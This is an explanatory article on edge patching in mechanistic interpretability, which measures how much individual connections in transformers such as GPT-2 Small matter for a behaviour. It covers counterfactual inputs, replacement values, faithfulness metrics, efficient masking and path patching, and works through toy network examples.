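# Edge patching: measuring which connections in a neural network matter, and whether learning strengthens them

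## What are the nodes and edges of a neural network?

Edge patching tests whether a particular connection in a trained neural network matters for a particular behaviour. A researcher replaces the signal that one part of the network sends to one other part with the signal from a different input, and measures how much the output changes. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a network does in terms of its internal parts.

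### Weights, activations and gradients

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. An activation is the number, or list of numbers (a vector), that some part of the network outputs on a given input, so activations change from one input to the next. The simplest part is a neuron, which multiplies each incoming activation by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0.

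A gradient is the slope of one quantity with respect to another, or how fast the first changes when the second changes slightly. If the gradient of the output with respect to some activation is 3, raising that activation by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.03. The slope can differ at other activation values, so the same gradient may poorly predict the effect of changing the activation by 2. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, computes the gradient of the network's error with respect to every weight and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. Interpretability researchers also take gradients with respect to activations, to estimate the effect of an intervention with little compute.

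### The graph of a transformer

A computational graph represents a network's calculation as nodes and edges. Each node computes something, and each edge carries the result of one node, the sender, into the input of another, the receiver. In a small network of neurons, each edge has its own weight, which scales the sending neuron's activation.

Defining the graph takes more care for language models. Nearly all of them are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a vector, called its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another's, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, a group of neurons that processes each position separately. Researchers usually treat each head and each MLP block as a node, with one more node for the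 input embeddings and one for the output.

One might expect edges only between neighbouring layers, since data from layer 2 has to get past layers 3 to 8 before it arrives at layer 9. In a transformer, though, a layer adds its result to a running total and leaves what was already there in place. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this total the residual stream, and most later work on circuits follows their account. Every component reads the stream, computes something from it, and adds its own output back in. What a component reads is therefore a sum:

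input to a component = token embedding + the outputs of all earlier components

The input to layer 9 is a sum that still includes the output of a head in layer 2 as one of its terms. A researcher can isolate that term from the others. A component in between may cancel it by writing the opposite vector, but the sum still contains both terms, and each comes from a different component. So each component has an edge to every component that reads the stream after it writes, no matter how many layers are between them.

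The split into contributions is exact for the stream itself, but transformers usually rescale the stream just before a component reads it, a step called layer normalisation. The scale depends on the whole sum, so how much a given contribution counts after rescaling depends partly on the size of everything else in the sum. Elhage and colleagues set this step aside, reasoning that it is a linear operation up to a variable scaling factor.

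An edge of this kind is a route that carries a whole vector, and it does not correspond to any single weight in the model. The weights at both ends affect what passes through. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers draw edges between distant layers because the residual stream is additive, although the implementation adds the contributions into one total and does not keep them separate. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, accordingly define edges as "abstract objects that reflect information flow" between two nodes.

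The graph has an edge wherever a signal could pass from sender to receiver, including the many cases where the receiver barely responds to what the sender wrote. The graph alone therefore shows very little about which edges a behaviour depends on, and finding them requires intervening on the network.

### How many edges there are

The nodes and edges of a neural network depend on the level of detail, and published counts for the same model, GPT-2 Small, differ by a factor of almost three. OpenAI released GPT-2 Small in 2019, and it is still the usual test bed for this kind of work. Each of its 12 layers has 12 attention heads and one MLP block.

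*Circuit Breaking* (Li, Davies and Nadeau, 2023) treats the 144 attention heads, the 12 MLP blocks, the input and the output as nodes. These 158 nodes form 12,403 pairs. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so none can receive another's output. Excluding those 792 pairs leaves 11,611 edges.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) gives 32,491 edges for the same network because it counts each edge into an attention head three times. A head computes three things from the stream, each with its own weights: a query at the current position, and a key and a value at each position it might attend to. The match between query and key determines how strongly the head attends to a position, and the value determines what it copies from there. An earlier component can therefore influence a head separately through its query, key and value. Of the 11,611 edges, 10,440 end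 at an attention head. Counting those three times and the other 1,171 once gives 32,491. Both figures are right, so a claim such as "the circuit contains 2% of the edges" means little unless the reader knows which figure is the denominator.

The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) reports 3.88 million edges for CodeLlama-13B when heads are split in the same way. That model is about a hundred times the size of GPT-2 Small.

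Nodes can also be smaller, such as single MLP neurons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studied five models with between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, but between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons. Even 229,376 neurons form more than 20 billion pairs. Other researchers use learned features as nodes, meaning directions in an activation vector that a separately trained network picks out. Some researchers treat each node as a separate node at each token position, so a head acting on the last word of a sentence and the same head acting on the second word count as two nodes.

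### A standard task: who received the drink?

An edge matters for a particular behaviour, so the experiment needs a well-defined one. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the most common choice, indirect object identification. The model is given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and has to supply the next word, "Mary". A simple procedure can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and outputting the one that is left. This gives researchers something definite to look for when they test whether GPT-2 Small does anything similar internally.

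The experiment uses two runs. In the clean run the model processes the sentence under study. In the counterfactual run it processes a matched sentence that differs in the respect that matters and in as little else as possible. Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name, such as "Sally". The sentence keeps its length and grammar, but neither Mary nor John now occurs twice, and the model finds the two about equally likely. Wang and colleagues changed more, and replaced all the names with three unrelated random ones. (One could also change the second "John" to "Mary", which would make "John" the right answer.)

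The choice of counterfactual affects which activations differ between the two runs. A transformer of this type reads from left to right, so everything it computes before the first changed word is identical in both runs. If only the second "John" changes, the activations at the earlier words "Mary" and "John" stay the same, and swapping them between the runs has no effect. With three random names, those activations change too. Mueller and colleagues conclude more generally that the counterfactual largely defines the task. If a name is replaced with a random one, the experiment measures how the model prefers the right name to a random name, which is slightly different from how it comes up with the right name at all.

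The metric is a single number that the researcher reads from the output. A language model gives every token a score, the logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. For this task the usual metric is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Anything that raises both logits equally, such as evidence that a name should come next, cancels out. Over 100,000 sentences, Wang and colleagues found an average logit difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 Small, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of cases, but its average probability was only 49%, because other words can also follow. In the counterfactual run with "Sally", the logit difference should fall to around zero.

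### Circuits and faithfulness

A circuit is a small set of nodes and edges that researchers claim carries out the behaviour. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit with 26 attention heads for the task above. The usual test of such a claim is faithfulness, which measures how closely the model's behaviour matches its original behaviour when researchers patch everything outside the circuit.

In the procedure Hanna and colleagues describe, the model runs on the clean sentence. Each node receives the usual sum of earlier outputs, except that for every edge outside the circuit, the sender's output from the counterfactual run replaces its current output. A circuit with every edge therefore reproduces the clean run, and one with no edges reproduces the counterfactual run. A circuit is interesting if the model still answers "Mary" when nearly all the edges carry counterfactual signals. Hanna and colleagues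 aimed for circuits with 1 to 2% of the edges that keep at least 85% of the model's performance.

To compare tasks, researchers put the result on a common scale:

faithfulness = (metric with only the circuit intact − metric in the counterfactual run) / (metric in the clean run − metric in the counterfactual run)

Suppose the logit difference is 3.6 in the clean run and 0 in the counterfactual run. A circuit that yields 2.7 then has a faithfulness of 0.75. A value of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the model's logit difference. Values above 1 are possible because some components lower the logit difference, and a circuit may leave them out. Wang and colleagues used a slightly different test. They switched off whole nodes outside the circuit by fixing each at its average over the random-name sentences, then subtracted the circuit's logit difference from the model's. The gap was 0.46 and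 the model's logit difference was 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's performance.

A circuit can be highly faithful and still be incomplete. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model with two identical circuits in parallel, either of which is enough to produce the behaviour. A researcher who finds only one of them will get a perfect faithfulness score but miss half of the mechanism.

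It also does not make a circuit specific to its task, and here the level of detail matters again. Li and Subramani scored the nodes of their five models on six tasks, kept the top 10% for each example, and defined a task's circuit as the nodes that recurred in at least half of the examples. With heads and MLP blocks as nodes, the median overlap between one example's nodes and the task's circuit was 88.6% under one scoring method and 78.4% under another. With neurons as nodes, it was about 4% under both. The coarse circuits were therefore more consistent across examples, but they were not very specific to their tasks. Disabling a task's own coarse circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than disabling the circuits of the other tasks (5.4 points under the second method), largely because the same MLP blocks appeared in all of them. Li and Subramani selected nodes,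 which then determined the edges, so their result does not settle how specific a circuit would be if one selected the edges themselves, though it does give a reason to try.

### A toy network

A network small enough to check by hand will help with the experiments that follow. It has one sender, A, which feeds two receivers, B and C:

B = ReLU(A)

C = ReLU(A)

y = 3B − 3C + 1

The output y also serves as the metric. The edges from A to B and from A to C each represent a single weight of 1. In the clean run A is 2, so B and C are both 2, and y = 6 − 6 + 1 = 1. In the counterfactual run A is 0, so B and C are both 0, and y = 0 − 0 + 1 = 1. Unlike the two sentences about Mary and John, these two runs produce the same output, even though every activation before it differs.

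## How does edge patching measure the effect of one connection?

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) formally defines edge patching for any network that can be drawn as a graph.

### The definition

The nodes N₀, N₁, …, Nₙ are ordered so that each node comes after all the nodes it takes input from. N₀ is the input and Nₙ is the output. An edge e = (Nⱼ, Nᵢ, z) means that the receiver Nᵢ takes the output of the sender Nⱼ as its z-th input. The index z distinguishes between edges that connect the same two nodes, such as the separate edges into a head's query, key and value.

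Patching the edge e with a value a, on an input x, takes three steps:

1. Compute every node before the receiver in the normal way.
2. Compute the receiver with a as its z-th input instead of Nⱼ(x), and with all its other inputs unchanged.
3. Compute each later node in order from its immediate inputs, and return the output Nₙ.

Write M(x) for the normal output and Mₑ(x, a) for the output after these steps. If x is the clean input, x′ the counterfactual input and L the metric, the change in the metric is the edge effect:

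edge effect = L(Mₑ(x, Nⱼ(x′))) − L(M(x))

The sender itself keeps its clean activation, and every other node that reads from it still gets that activation. Nodes after the receiver can change, but only because the receiver's output has changed. (If one gave the same value a to every edge leaving the sender, the result would be node patching.)

A negative effect means that the patch lowered the metric, so the clean signal on that edge was raising it relative to the counterfactual signal. Some researchers drop the sign. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, measure an edge's impact as

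|L(x | do(E = e′)) − L(x)|

where E is the signal on the edge and e′ is its counterfactual value. The "do" comes from the mathematics of causation and marks a quantity that the experimenter sets, as opposed to one that merely happens to have that value. The absolute value is convenient for ranking edges by size, but it gives the same score to an edge that supports the right answer and one that works against it.

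### The procedure in a transformer

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a head in layer 7 of GPT-2 Small helps the model choose "Mary" over "John" by way of a particular head in layer 9. The experiment goes like this:

1. Run the model on the counterfactual sentence, the one with "Sally", and store the output of the layer-7 head.
2. Run the model on the clean sentence and record the logit difference.
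3. Run the clean sentence again. When the calculation arrives at the layer-9 head, copy the residual stream that the head is about to read, and add the stored output minus the layer-7 head's current output. Give this altered copy to the layer-9 head only.
4. Let the run finish, read the logit difference, and subtract the clean one.

Step 3 works because the stream is a sum. If s is the layer-7 head's current output, s′ is its stored counterfactual output and r is everything else in the stream, then

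(s + r) + (s′ − s) = s′ + r

so adding the difference swaps one term and leaves the others alone. The original stream continues unaltered, and the other heads in layer 9 read the original, as does the MLP block apart from whatever the patched head has meanwhile added. Patching only the query, key or value edge is the same operation, applied to one of the head's three inputs.

The result from one pair of sentences may reflect some quirk of those sentences, so researchers usually repeat the experiment over many pairs and average the results.

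### The toy network

In the toy network from the previous section, y = 3B − 3C + 1. A is 2 in the clean run and 0 in the counterfactual run, and y is 1 in both.

To patch the edge from A to B, we run the clean input but give B the value 0 instead of 2. C still receives 2.

B = ReLU(0) = 0

C = ReLU(2) = 2

y = 3 × 0 − 3 × 2 + 1 = −5

The edge effect is −5 − 1 = −6. Patching the edge from A to C instead gives B = 2 and C = 0, so y = 6 − 0 + 1 = 7, and the edge effect is 7 − 1 = +6.

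The signal from A to B therefore raises y by 6 in the clean run, and the signal from A to C lowers it by 6. If we used absolute values, both edges would score 6, and we couldn't tell that they change y in opposite directions.

Neither the clean run nor the counterfactual run outputs −5 or 7. No value of A can produce the patched network's state, since B and C always receive the same number in normal operation. Any edge patch mixes two runs in this way, and in a large network the mixture can be unnatural enough to give misleading results.

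### The patch also rescales the receiver's other inputs

In a real transformer, the patched signal enters before the receiver's layer normalisation. Li and Janson write this step as dividing the vector by its length, leaving out a few other operations that do not matter here. Replacing one term changes the vector's length, which changes the scale of all the other terms.

For example, a stream might have two numbers per position, with the sender contributing (3, 0) and everything else contributing (0, 4). The sum is (3, 4), which has length 5, and dividing by that length gives the receiver (0.6, 0.8). If a patch replaces the sender's contribution with (0, 0), the sum becomes (0, 4), which has length 4, and the receiver gets (0, 1). The second number rises from 0.8 to 1 even though it comes entirely from other components, whose contribution the patch didn't change.

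An edge effect therefore combines the loss of the sender's signal with a change in how strongly the receiver's other inputs are scaled. Holding the scale fixed at its clean value would separate the two, but the definition above lets it change because it treats the normalisation as part of the receiver. That seems reasonable, since a sender that writes a large vector does shrink the other contributions in the unpatched model. The change in scale should be small when the sender contributes little to the length of the stream, and it matters more when a researcher patches many edges into the same receiver.

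### What to put in place of the signal

Step 1 above stored an activation from a matched counterfactual sentence. Other replacement values are also in use, and they can give very different answers about the same edge:

- **Zero:** the receiver gets a vector of zeros from the sender.
- **Mean:** the receiver gets the sender's average output over some set of inputs.
- **Resampled:** the receiver gets the sender's output on another input drawn at random.
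- **Counterfactual:** the receiver gets the sender's output on the matched input.
- **Optimised:** the receiver gets whichever constant does the least damage on average, which Li and Janson find by gradient descent.

(Terminology varies, and some papers use "resampling" for the matched input as well.) Here is the toy edge from A to B under each choice, supposing that the data consist of the two inputs A = 2 and A = 0:

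| Replacement | What B receives in the clean run | y | Edge effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −5 | −6 |
| Mean | 1 | −2 | −3 |
| Resampled | 2 or 0, equally often | 1 or −5 | −3 on average |
| Counterfactual | 0 | −5 | −6 |
| Optimised (for squared error) | 1 | −2 | −3 |

Zero and the counterfactual value agree only because A is 0 in the counterfactual run. The optimised value equals the mean because y is linear in B's input, at least for positive inputs. Li and Janson prove this in general for squared error, but note that the mean can be an arbitrarily poor choice when the rest of the model is far from linear.

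Zero is the easiest replacement value because it doesn't require a second run, but it isn't inherently neutral for a component. Li and colleagues, who used both zeros and means in their work on GPT-2 Small, observe that a zero can be unusual enough to act as a strong signal itself. They think the mean better represents a lack of information, because it is the natural guess for a sender's output when you can't see it.

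Li and Janson divide the damage from a replacement into two parts. Deletion is the damage from losing information the model needed. Spoofing is the damage from introducing wrong information, which makes the model process the input as if it were a different input or something unlike its training data. In their example, a classifier receives one of two inputs and relies on a single component to distinguish them. Deleting that component's information should make the classifier assign each label a probability of 0.5. Replacing the component's activation with the one from the other input makes the classifier certain of the wrong label. They measure the damage with KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is about 0.69 in the first case and infinite in the second.

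Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found the same contrast in a real model, Pythia-2.8B. The task was to name a famous athlete's sport from three options. When they replaced the activations throughout the model with means, accuracy fell to about 33%, the same as guessing. When they used activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, accuracy fell to 0%, because those activations carried information pointing to a wrong answer.

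Li and Janson estimated how much of a typical score is spoofing by comparing replacement values on the Mary and John task, patching whole heads and MLP blocks. For the median component, the optimised constant did 11% as much damage as zeros, 18% as much as resampled activations and 33% as much as means. No input-independent replacement can do less damage than the best constant, so they attribute all the excess to spoofing. They found a similar pattern with edges. For circuits of 1,000 edges, with all edges outside the circuit patched, the optimised constants gave a KL divergence 88% lower than resampling, 62% lower than means and 32% lower than counterfactual values.

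Li and Janson acknowledge that an optimised constant, because it is chosen to rescue performance, may bring out mechanisms that the model did not previously use for the task. Optimised constants also measure something slightly different from counterfactual values, which show whether an edge carries the difference between two particular inputs. In the name task, that difference is the thing under study, so sending the wrong information is a good test. The two methods still rank the components of this task similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 between counterfactual values and zeros. The main practical difficulty with counterfactuals is that somebody has to invent the matched inputs, and suitable ones may not exist for broad behaviours.

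Whether an edge matters can depend on the replacement value. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a program instead of trained, so the correct algorithm is known. At each position, the program outputs the proportion of characters so far that are an "x". One edge, from the input to an attention head in the second layer, supplies only the positions of the characters. Positions are the same in every input of a given length, so patching this edge with a signal from another input has no effect. Patching it with zeros removes the position information and breaks the program. Conmy and colleagues had counted the edge as part of the true circuit and faulted three automatic search methods for not recovering that circuit completely. But those methods used or approximated activations from other inputs, and under that kind of patching the edge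 is not part of the circuit. Miller and colleagues redid the comparison, using the same kind of patching to define the true circuit and applying all three methods to edges, and each method recovered the circuit perfectly.

I would not expect either standard to be right for every purpose: 

whether working out positions is part of the task is a decision for the researcher.

The choice of replacement values can also make a large difference in trained models. Li and colleagues looked for edges whose removal would stop GPT-2 Small from producing toxic text. They needed 12 edges with zeros and 84 with means for a broadly similar result, although they also changed one training setting between the two searches. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) patches edges with counterfactual activations and then checks some of its circuits with means. On a task of completing documentation for Python functions, one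 circuit in Llama-3.2-1B still had an accuracy of 0.92 with means, while circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B fell to 0.00.

### Which run receives the patch

The procedure so far puts a counterfactual signal into a clean run, which researchers often call noising. The reverse, often called denoising, puts a clean signal into a counterfactual run to see whether it restores the right answer.

Noising tests whether the clean signal on an edge is necessary, given that all the other edges carry clean signals. Denoising tests whether it is sufficient to change the output, given that all the other edges carry counterfactual signals. The two tests can disagree completely. Consider a receiver R that reads from two senders, P and Q, which both output 1 in the clean run and 0 in the counterfactual run. R might need both signals, or either might be enough:

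| Receiver | Clean run | Noising one edge | Counterfactual run | Denoising one edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R = ReLU(P + Q − 1), needs both | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R = 1 − ReLU(1 − P − Q), needs either | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Noising detects both edges if R needs both signals, but misses both if either signal is enough. Denoising gives the opposite result in each case. So an edge effect of zero under only one of these methods is weak evidence that the edge is irrelevant.

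Denoising also needs careful interpretation, because the stored clean output of a late component already includes what earlier components computed for it. If a clean signal from layer 10 restores the answer "Mary", the edge delivers enough information to restore it, but layers 0 to 9 may have done most of the computation.

The same choice applies to whole circuits, where a researcher can patch either the circuit's edges or all the others. Miller and colleagues set out the four combinations. In a clean run, patching counterfactual signals into the circuit's edges should destroy the behaviour, while patching them into all the other edges should leave it intact. In a counterfactual run, patching clean signals into the circuit's edges should restore the behaviour, while patching them into all the others should not.

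The faithfulness test described earlier patches all the edges outside the circuit in a clean run. Miller and colleagues point out an advantage of this: information specific to the clean input can only travel through the circuit. If one instead patches clean signals into the circuit during a counterfactual run, their effects can also reach the output through other edges.

Li and colleagues looked for a set of edges that the model needs to produce toxic text, rather than a set that could produce it unaided. A set of edges that disables a mechanism when cut can be much smaller than the mechanism itself, and theirs has 12 edges, about 0.1% of the graph. Cutting them lowered the average toxicity score from 0.94 to 0.57 on the prompts that had drawn the most toxic continuations from the original model, which is far from fully disabling the mechanism.

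### The metric

The sign of the logit difference shows which name the model favours. Because the measure ignores anything that favours both names equally, it is useful for studying how the model chooses between Mary and John, but less useful for studying how it predicts that a name should come next.

KL divergence compares the model's whole output distribution before and after the patch. It is 0 when nothing changes and positive otherwise, so it counts a patch that improves the model's answer as damage too. Li and Janson prefer it for this reason. A model may contain components that lower its performance on one task because they help elsewhere, and a metric that rewards correct answers would encourage researchers to leave those components out of the explanation. The cost is that KL divergence also registers changes that have nothing to do with the task, and it does not show whether an edge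 supports the right answer or opposes it. (It also has a slope of zero at the clean run, which makes it useless for the simplest gradient-based estimates.)

Accuracy is the crudest of the common metrics. If a patch lowers the logit difference from 3.6 to 0.5, "Mary" still has the higher logit, so the model's accuracy on that sentence doesn't change.

The result also depends on whether the ratio is calculated before or after averaging. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit difference over all sentences, with and without patching, and then took the ratio. Miller and colleagues calculated the ratio for each sentence and then averaged, which gave substantially higher percentages for the same circuit. Some sentences scored tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the model's own logit difference, which is the denominator, was close to zero. An edge's mean effect can look reasonable even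 when the results vary widely between sentences, so the spread is worth checking before relying on the mean.

### One token position or all of them

A transformer component outputs a separate vector at every token position. By default, the patching library AutoCircuit treats an edge as the whole set of these vectors and replaces them together. It can also give each position its own edges, so that a researcher can patch a head's signal at the second "John" alone.

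Patching by position shows which components exchange the relevant information and at which positions in the sentence. It needs matched sentences that line up word for word, because the activation at position 10 of one sentence replaces the activation at position 10 of the other. It also multiplies the number of edges by the number of tokens. The Mary and John sentence has 14 tokens, so the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 Small become about 455,000.

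Miller and colleagues tested how much this choice matters for the circuit of Wang and colleagues. They also tested the choices between means and resampled activations, and between patching nodes and patching edges. The original test, which gave a score of 87%, patched nodes with means at specific positions. Patching at all positions consistently gave lower scores than patching at the positions in the circuit, and patching edges gave higher scores than patching nodes. With edges and specific positions, the median score was well over 100%. This result is awkward because that version of the test most closely matches what Wang and colleagues had claimed about the model. Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit as its discoverers specified it, with edge patches if they named edges and at particular positions if they named positions. They see no generally correct choice of replacement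 value, and ask researchers to report exactly what they did.

### Patching many edges in one run

Researchers patched edges before the method was called edge patching. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues removed edges one at a time, and Li and colleagues removed sets of them. Miller named the method in *How To Do Patching Fast* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong. He distinguished it from node patching and path patching, and wrote that no earlier work had named it explicitly. Syed and colleagues had already used a similar name, "edge attribution patching", for a method that estimates edge effects from gradients.

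The post also describes a fast implementation, now part of AutoCircuit, and credits Li and colleagues with introducing it. The obvious way to patch an edge is to write code that intercepts the calculation at the receiver and swaps in the new signal. Patching thousands of edges together this way is very slow because it interrupts the run thousands of times.

The faster method keeps two large arrays of numbers, each with one row for every sender. One holds the stored outputs from the counterfactual run. The other holds the current outputs, and the patched run fills it in as it goes. Each receiver also has a mask, which is a list with one number for each of its incoming edges. The receiver's input is then

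patched input = normal input + sum over all senders of mask × (stored output − current output)

A mask value of 0 leaves an edge unchanged and a value of 1 patches it. In the toy network, patching only the edge from A to B means setting B's mask to 1 and C's mask to 0. B receives 2 + 1 × (0 − 2) = 0, C receives 2 + 0 × (0 − 2) = 2, and y is −5 as before.

The formula subtracts the sender's current output, not its output from the clean run. With one patched edge, the two are identical because nothing before the receiver has changed. When several edges are patched, a sender may also be the receiver of an earlier patch, which changes its output from its clean value. Subtracting the clean output would then leave part of the sender's altered signal in the sum.

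The calculation is the same whichever edges the masks select, so a computer can patch any set of edges in one pass through the model. Miller and colleagues compared their code, AutoCircuit, with the original code of Conmy and colleagues by running the same search algorithm on a two-layer model with half a million parameters. AutoCircuit was much faster and, unlike the older code, took the same time however many edges the search included. *How To Do Patching Fast* acknowledges that some of the gain came from other optimisations in AutoCircuit, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of the masks.

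Edge patching works with layer normalisation if the model normalises only the copy of the stream that each component reads, because the stream itself remains a plain sum. GPT-2 and most later language models do this. The original transformer of 2017 and BERT, a language model from 2018, normalise the stream itself between layers, so the method fails on them. Miller described this limit in reply to a reader's question under the post, but said he knew of no model that it affected.

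Masks can also take values between 0 and 1, so that the receiver gets a blend of the current and the stored signal. Li and colleagues used such masks to search for their 12 edges. Their masks use the opposite convention, with 1 for an intact edge and 0 for a removed one. They started with every edge intact, adjusted all 11,611 mask values by gradient descent with a penalty on the number of edges removed, and then rounded each value to 0 or 1. The slope of the metric with respect to a mask value can also be used to estimate that edge's effect.

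Patching many edges in a single pass measures their joint effect, but not how much each edge contributed. The separate effects do not necessarily add up to the joint effect. Measuring every edge of GPT-2 Small individually still takes 32,491 patched runs for each pair of sentences.

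## What does patching an edge show that patching a neuron does not?

Patching an edge changes what one later component receives from a node, while patching the whole node, such as a neuron, changes what every later component receives from it. Edge patching can therefore show which later components the node acts on, and it can reveal effects that cancel each other out when the whole node is patched.

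### One receiver or all of them

Li and Janson define node patching in the same way as edge patching, except that the value a replaces the node's output itself. Every receiver then gets that value, so patching a node is the same as patching all its outgoing edges with a. In GPT-2 Small, a head in layer 0 has 145 outgoing edges if each pair of nodes counts once, and patching the head patches all of them in one run. A head in the last layer has only two, one to the MLP block in its layer and one to the output.

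In the toy network, patching node A with its counterfactual value reproduces the counterfactual run, where y is 1, the same as in the clean run. The two edge effects, −6 and +6, cancel, so the effect of patching A is 0. A researcher who patched only nodes would conclude that A is unimportant, even though patching either edge alone changes y by 6.

That conclusion is right in one sense, since y is 1 whatever the value of A. The edge patches also show that the network produces this constant by computing two equal contributions and subtracting one from the other. This would matter to anyone editing the network, because deleting B would make y depend on A.

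The edge effects add up to the node effect here because y is a weighted sum of B and C. Suppose instead that A falls from 1 to 0 and that y = 1 − ReLU(1 − B − C), so either B or C is enough to keep y at 1. Patching either edge alone then leaves y at 1, but patching A lowers it to 0. In this network, a researcher who patches only one edge at a time would miss y's dependence on A.

Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, describe how the effect of patching one path depends on its context, meaning which other paths the researcher patches in the same run. With k paths, each path has 2ᵏ⁻¹ possible contexts, and the usual experiment measures only the one where all the other paths are clean. In the last example, patching the edge from A to B has an effect of 0 if the other edge is clean and −1 if it is patched.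 The Shapley value, a standard average over contexts, assigns −0.5 to each edge, and these do add up to the node effect of −1. But nobody can measure every context in a network with thousands of edges.

### Cancellation in a trained network

I built the toy network so that its signals would cancel, so it isn't evidence of how trained networks behave. Liu and colleagues looked for cancellation in a small network they had trained to recognise handwritten digits. One neuron in its first hidden layer was very active on images of a 3 but contributed little to the network's score for "3". The signals leaving the neuron might all have been weak, or strong signals might have cancelled.

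To find out, Liu and colleagues split the neuron's contribution among the 16,384 paths from it to that score. The positive and negative totals were each about as large as for the digits where the neuron had a big net effect (it raised the score for "9" and lowered the score for "8"), so the signals were strong but cancelled. However, they had picked this neuron partly because its activity and its contribution were poorly correlated, so we can't infer from this result how common such neurons are. They also computed the contributions from gradients rather than by patching.

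Each of the first neuron's outgoing edges groups together the paths that pass through one second-layer neuron. Adding up the paths in each group hid much of the cancellation again, because most of the totals had the same sign. The opposing contributions showed up only in the individual paths, so patching an edge can hide cancellation further along, just as patching a neuron can.

### When patching the node is enough

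Node patching directly tests whether the output depends on a unit at all, for the inputs and replacement values used. It is also the right test for someone who plans to remove the whole unit, since it measures the effect of removing it.

Patching nodes also takes much less compute than patching edges. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) puts the number of runs at roughly one for each combination of input and component. GPT-2 Small has 157 nodes to patch, counting the embeddings but not the output. For 100 pairs of sentences, that makes 15,700 patched runs, compared with about 3.2 million for the 32,491 edges.

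*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) therefore recommends starting with large pieces of the model, moving to smaller ones, and testing individual connections last. This order avoids most of the runs, but it would drop a node like A in an early round. Because y is 1 for every value of A, patching A with any value would leave y unchanged.

Node patching also cannot distinguish a direct influence from one that passes through another node. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) describes a node that affects a second node both directly and through a third. Patching the first node measures its total effect on the second, while patching the edge between them measures only the direct effect. Without the direct connection, patching the node could still give the same result, but the edge effect would be zero.

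### Path patching in the name task

Wang and colleagues needed to separate direct from indirect effects to work out how GPT-2 Small chooses "Mary" over "John". They introduced path patching, which takes one sending head and a set of receivers, such as the queries of some later heads. It requires four runs:

1. Run the counterfactual sentence, with three random names, and store the activations.
2. Run the original sentence and store those activations.
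3. Run the original sentence with the sender's counterfactual output, holding every other head at its output from run 2 but letting the MLP blocks recompute. Record the queries that the receivers would now compute.
4. Run the original sentence normally, except for inserting the recorded queries, and read the logit difference.

Run 3 blocks every route from sender to receiver that goes through another head, but leaves open the direct route and any route through MLP blocks. An edge patch leaves open only the direct route, so the two patches can give very different results. Suppose a sender's output falls from 1 to 0, and an MLP block between it and the receiver adds twice the sender's output. In the clean run the receiver reads 1 + 2 = 3. After an edge patch it reads 0 + 2 = 2, because the MLP block still gets the sender's clean output. After Wang and colleagues' patch it reads 0 + 0 = 0.

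They worked backwards from the output, averaging over more than 200 pairs of sentences. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer number first, then head number, both counted from 0) directly raised the logit difference. These heads attend to a name, usually "Mary", and copy it to the output. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 directly lowered the logit difference.

Next, Wang and colleagues looked for heads that influenced the queries of the three copying heads, and found four: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. When they patched those signals, the copying heads attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". So in the clean run, the four earlier heads shift the copying heads' attention away from the repeated name. Patching the four as nodes could have shown that they matter, but not that they act by changing what later heads attend to.

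The experiment also found two heads in the trained network that resemble node A in the toy network. Heads 0.1 and 3.0, which detect repeated names, send signals to both the values and the keys of the four steering heads. Their effects on the logit difference through these two inputs had opposite signs. A node patch would combine the two effects into one number.

### Patching any set of paths

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to any set of paths from input to output. A researcher hypothesizes which paths matter, then feeds a counterfactual input to all the others. If the hypothesis is right, the output should barely change.

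Different paths share nodes, so the method first copies every shared node until each path has its own copy of the input. Take a network with two components, f₀ and f₁, that add their outputs to a residual stream:

G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x occurs four times, once for each path, and each occurrence can get its own label:

f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

Changing x₃ alone patches the path through f₀ and then f₁. For example, suppose f₀ doubles its input, f₁ squares its input, and x is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the counterfactual run. The clean output is 3² + 2 + 1 = 12. Setting x₃ to 0 gives 1² + 2 + 1 = 4. Patching f₀ as a node also changes x₁, which gives 1² + 0 + 1 = 2.

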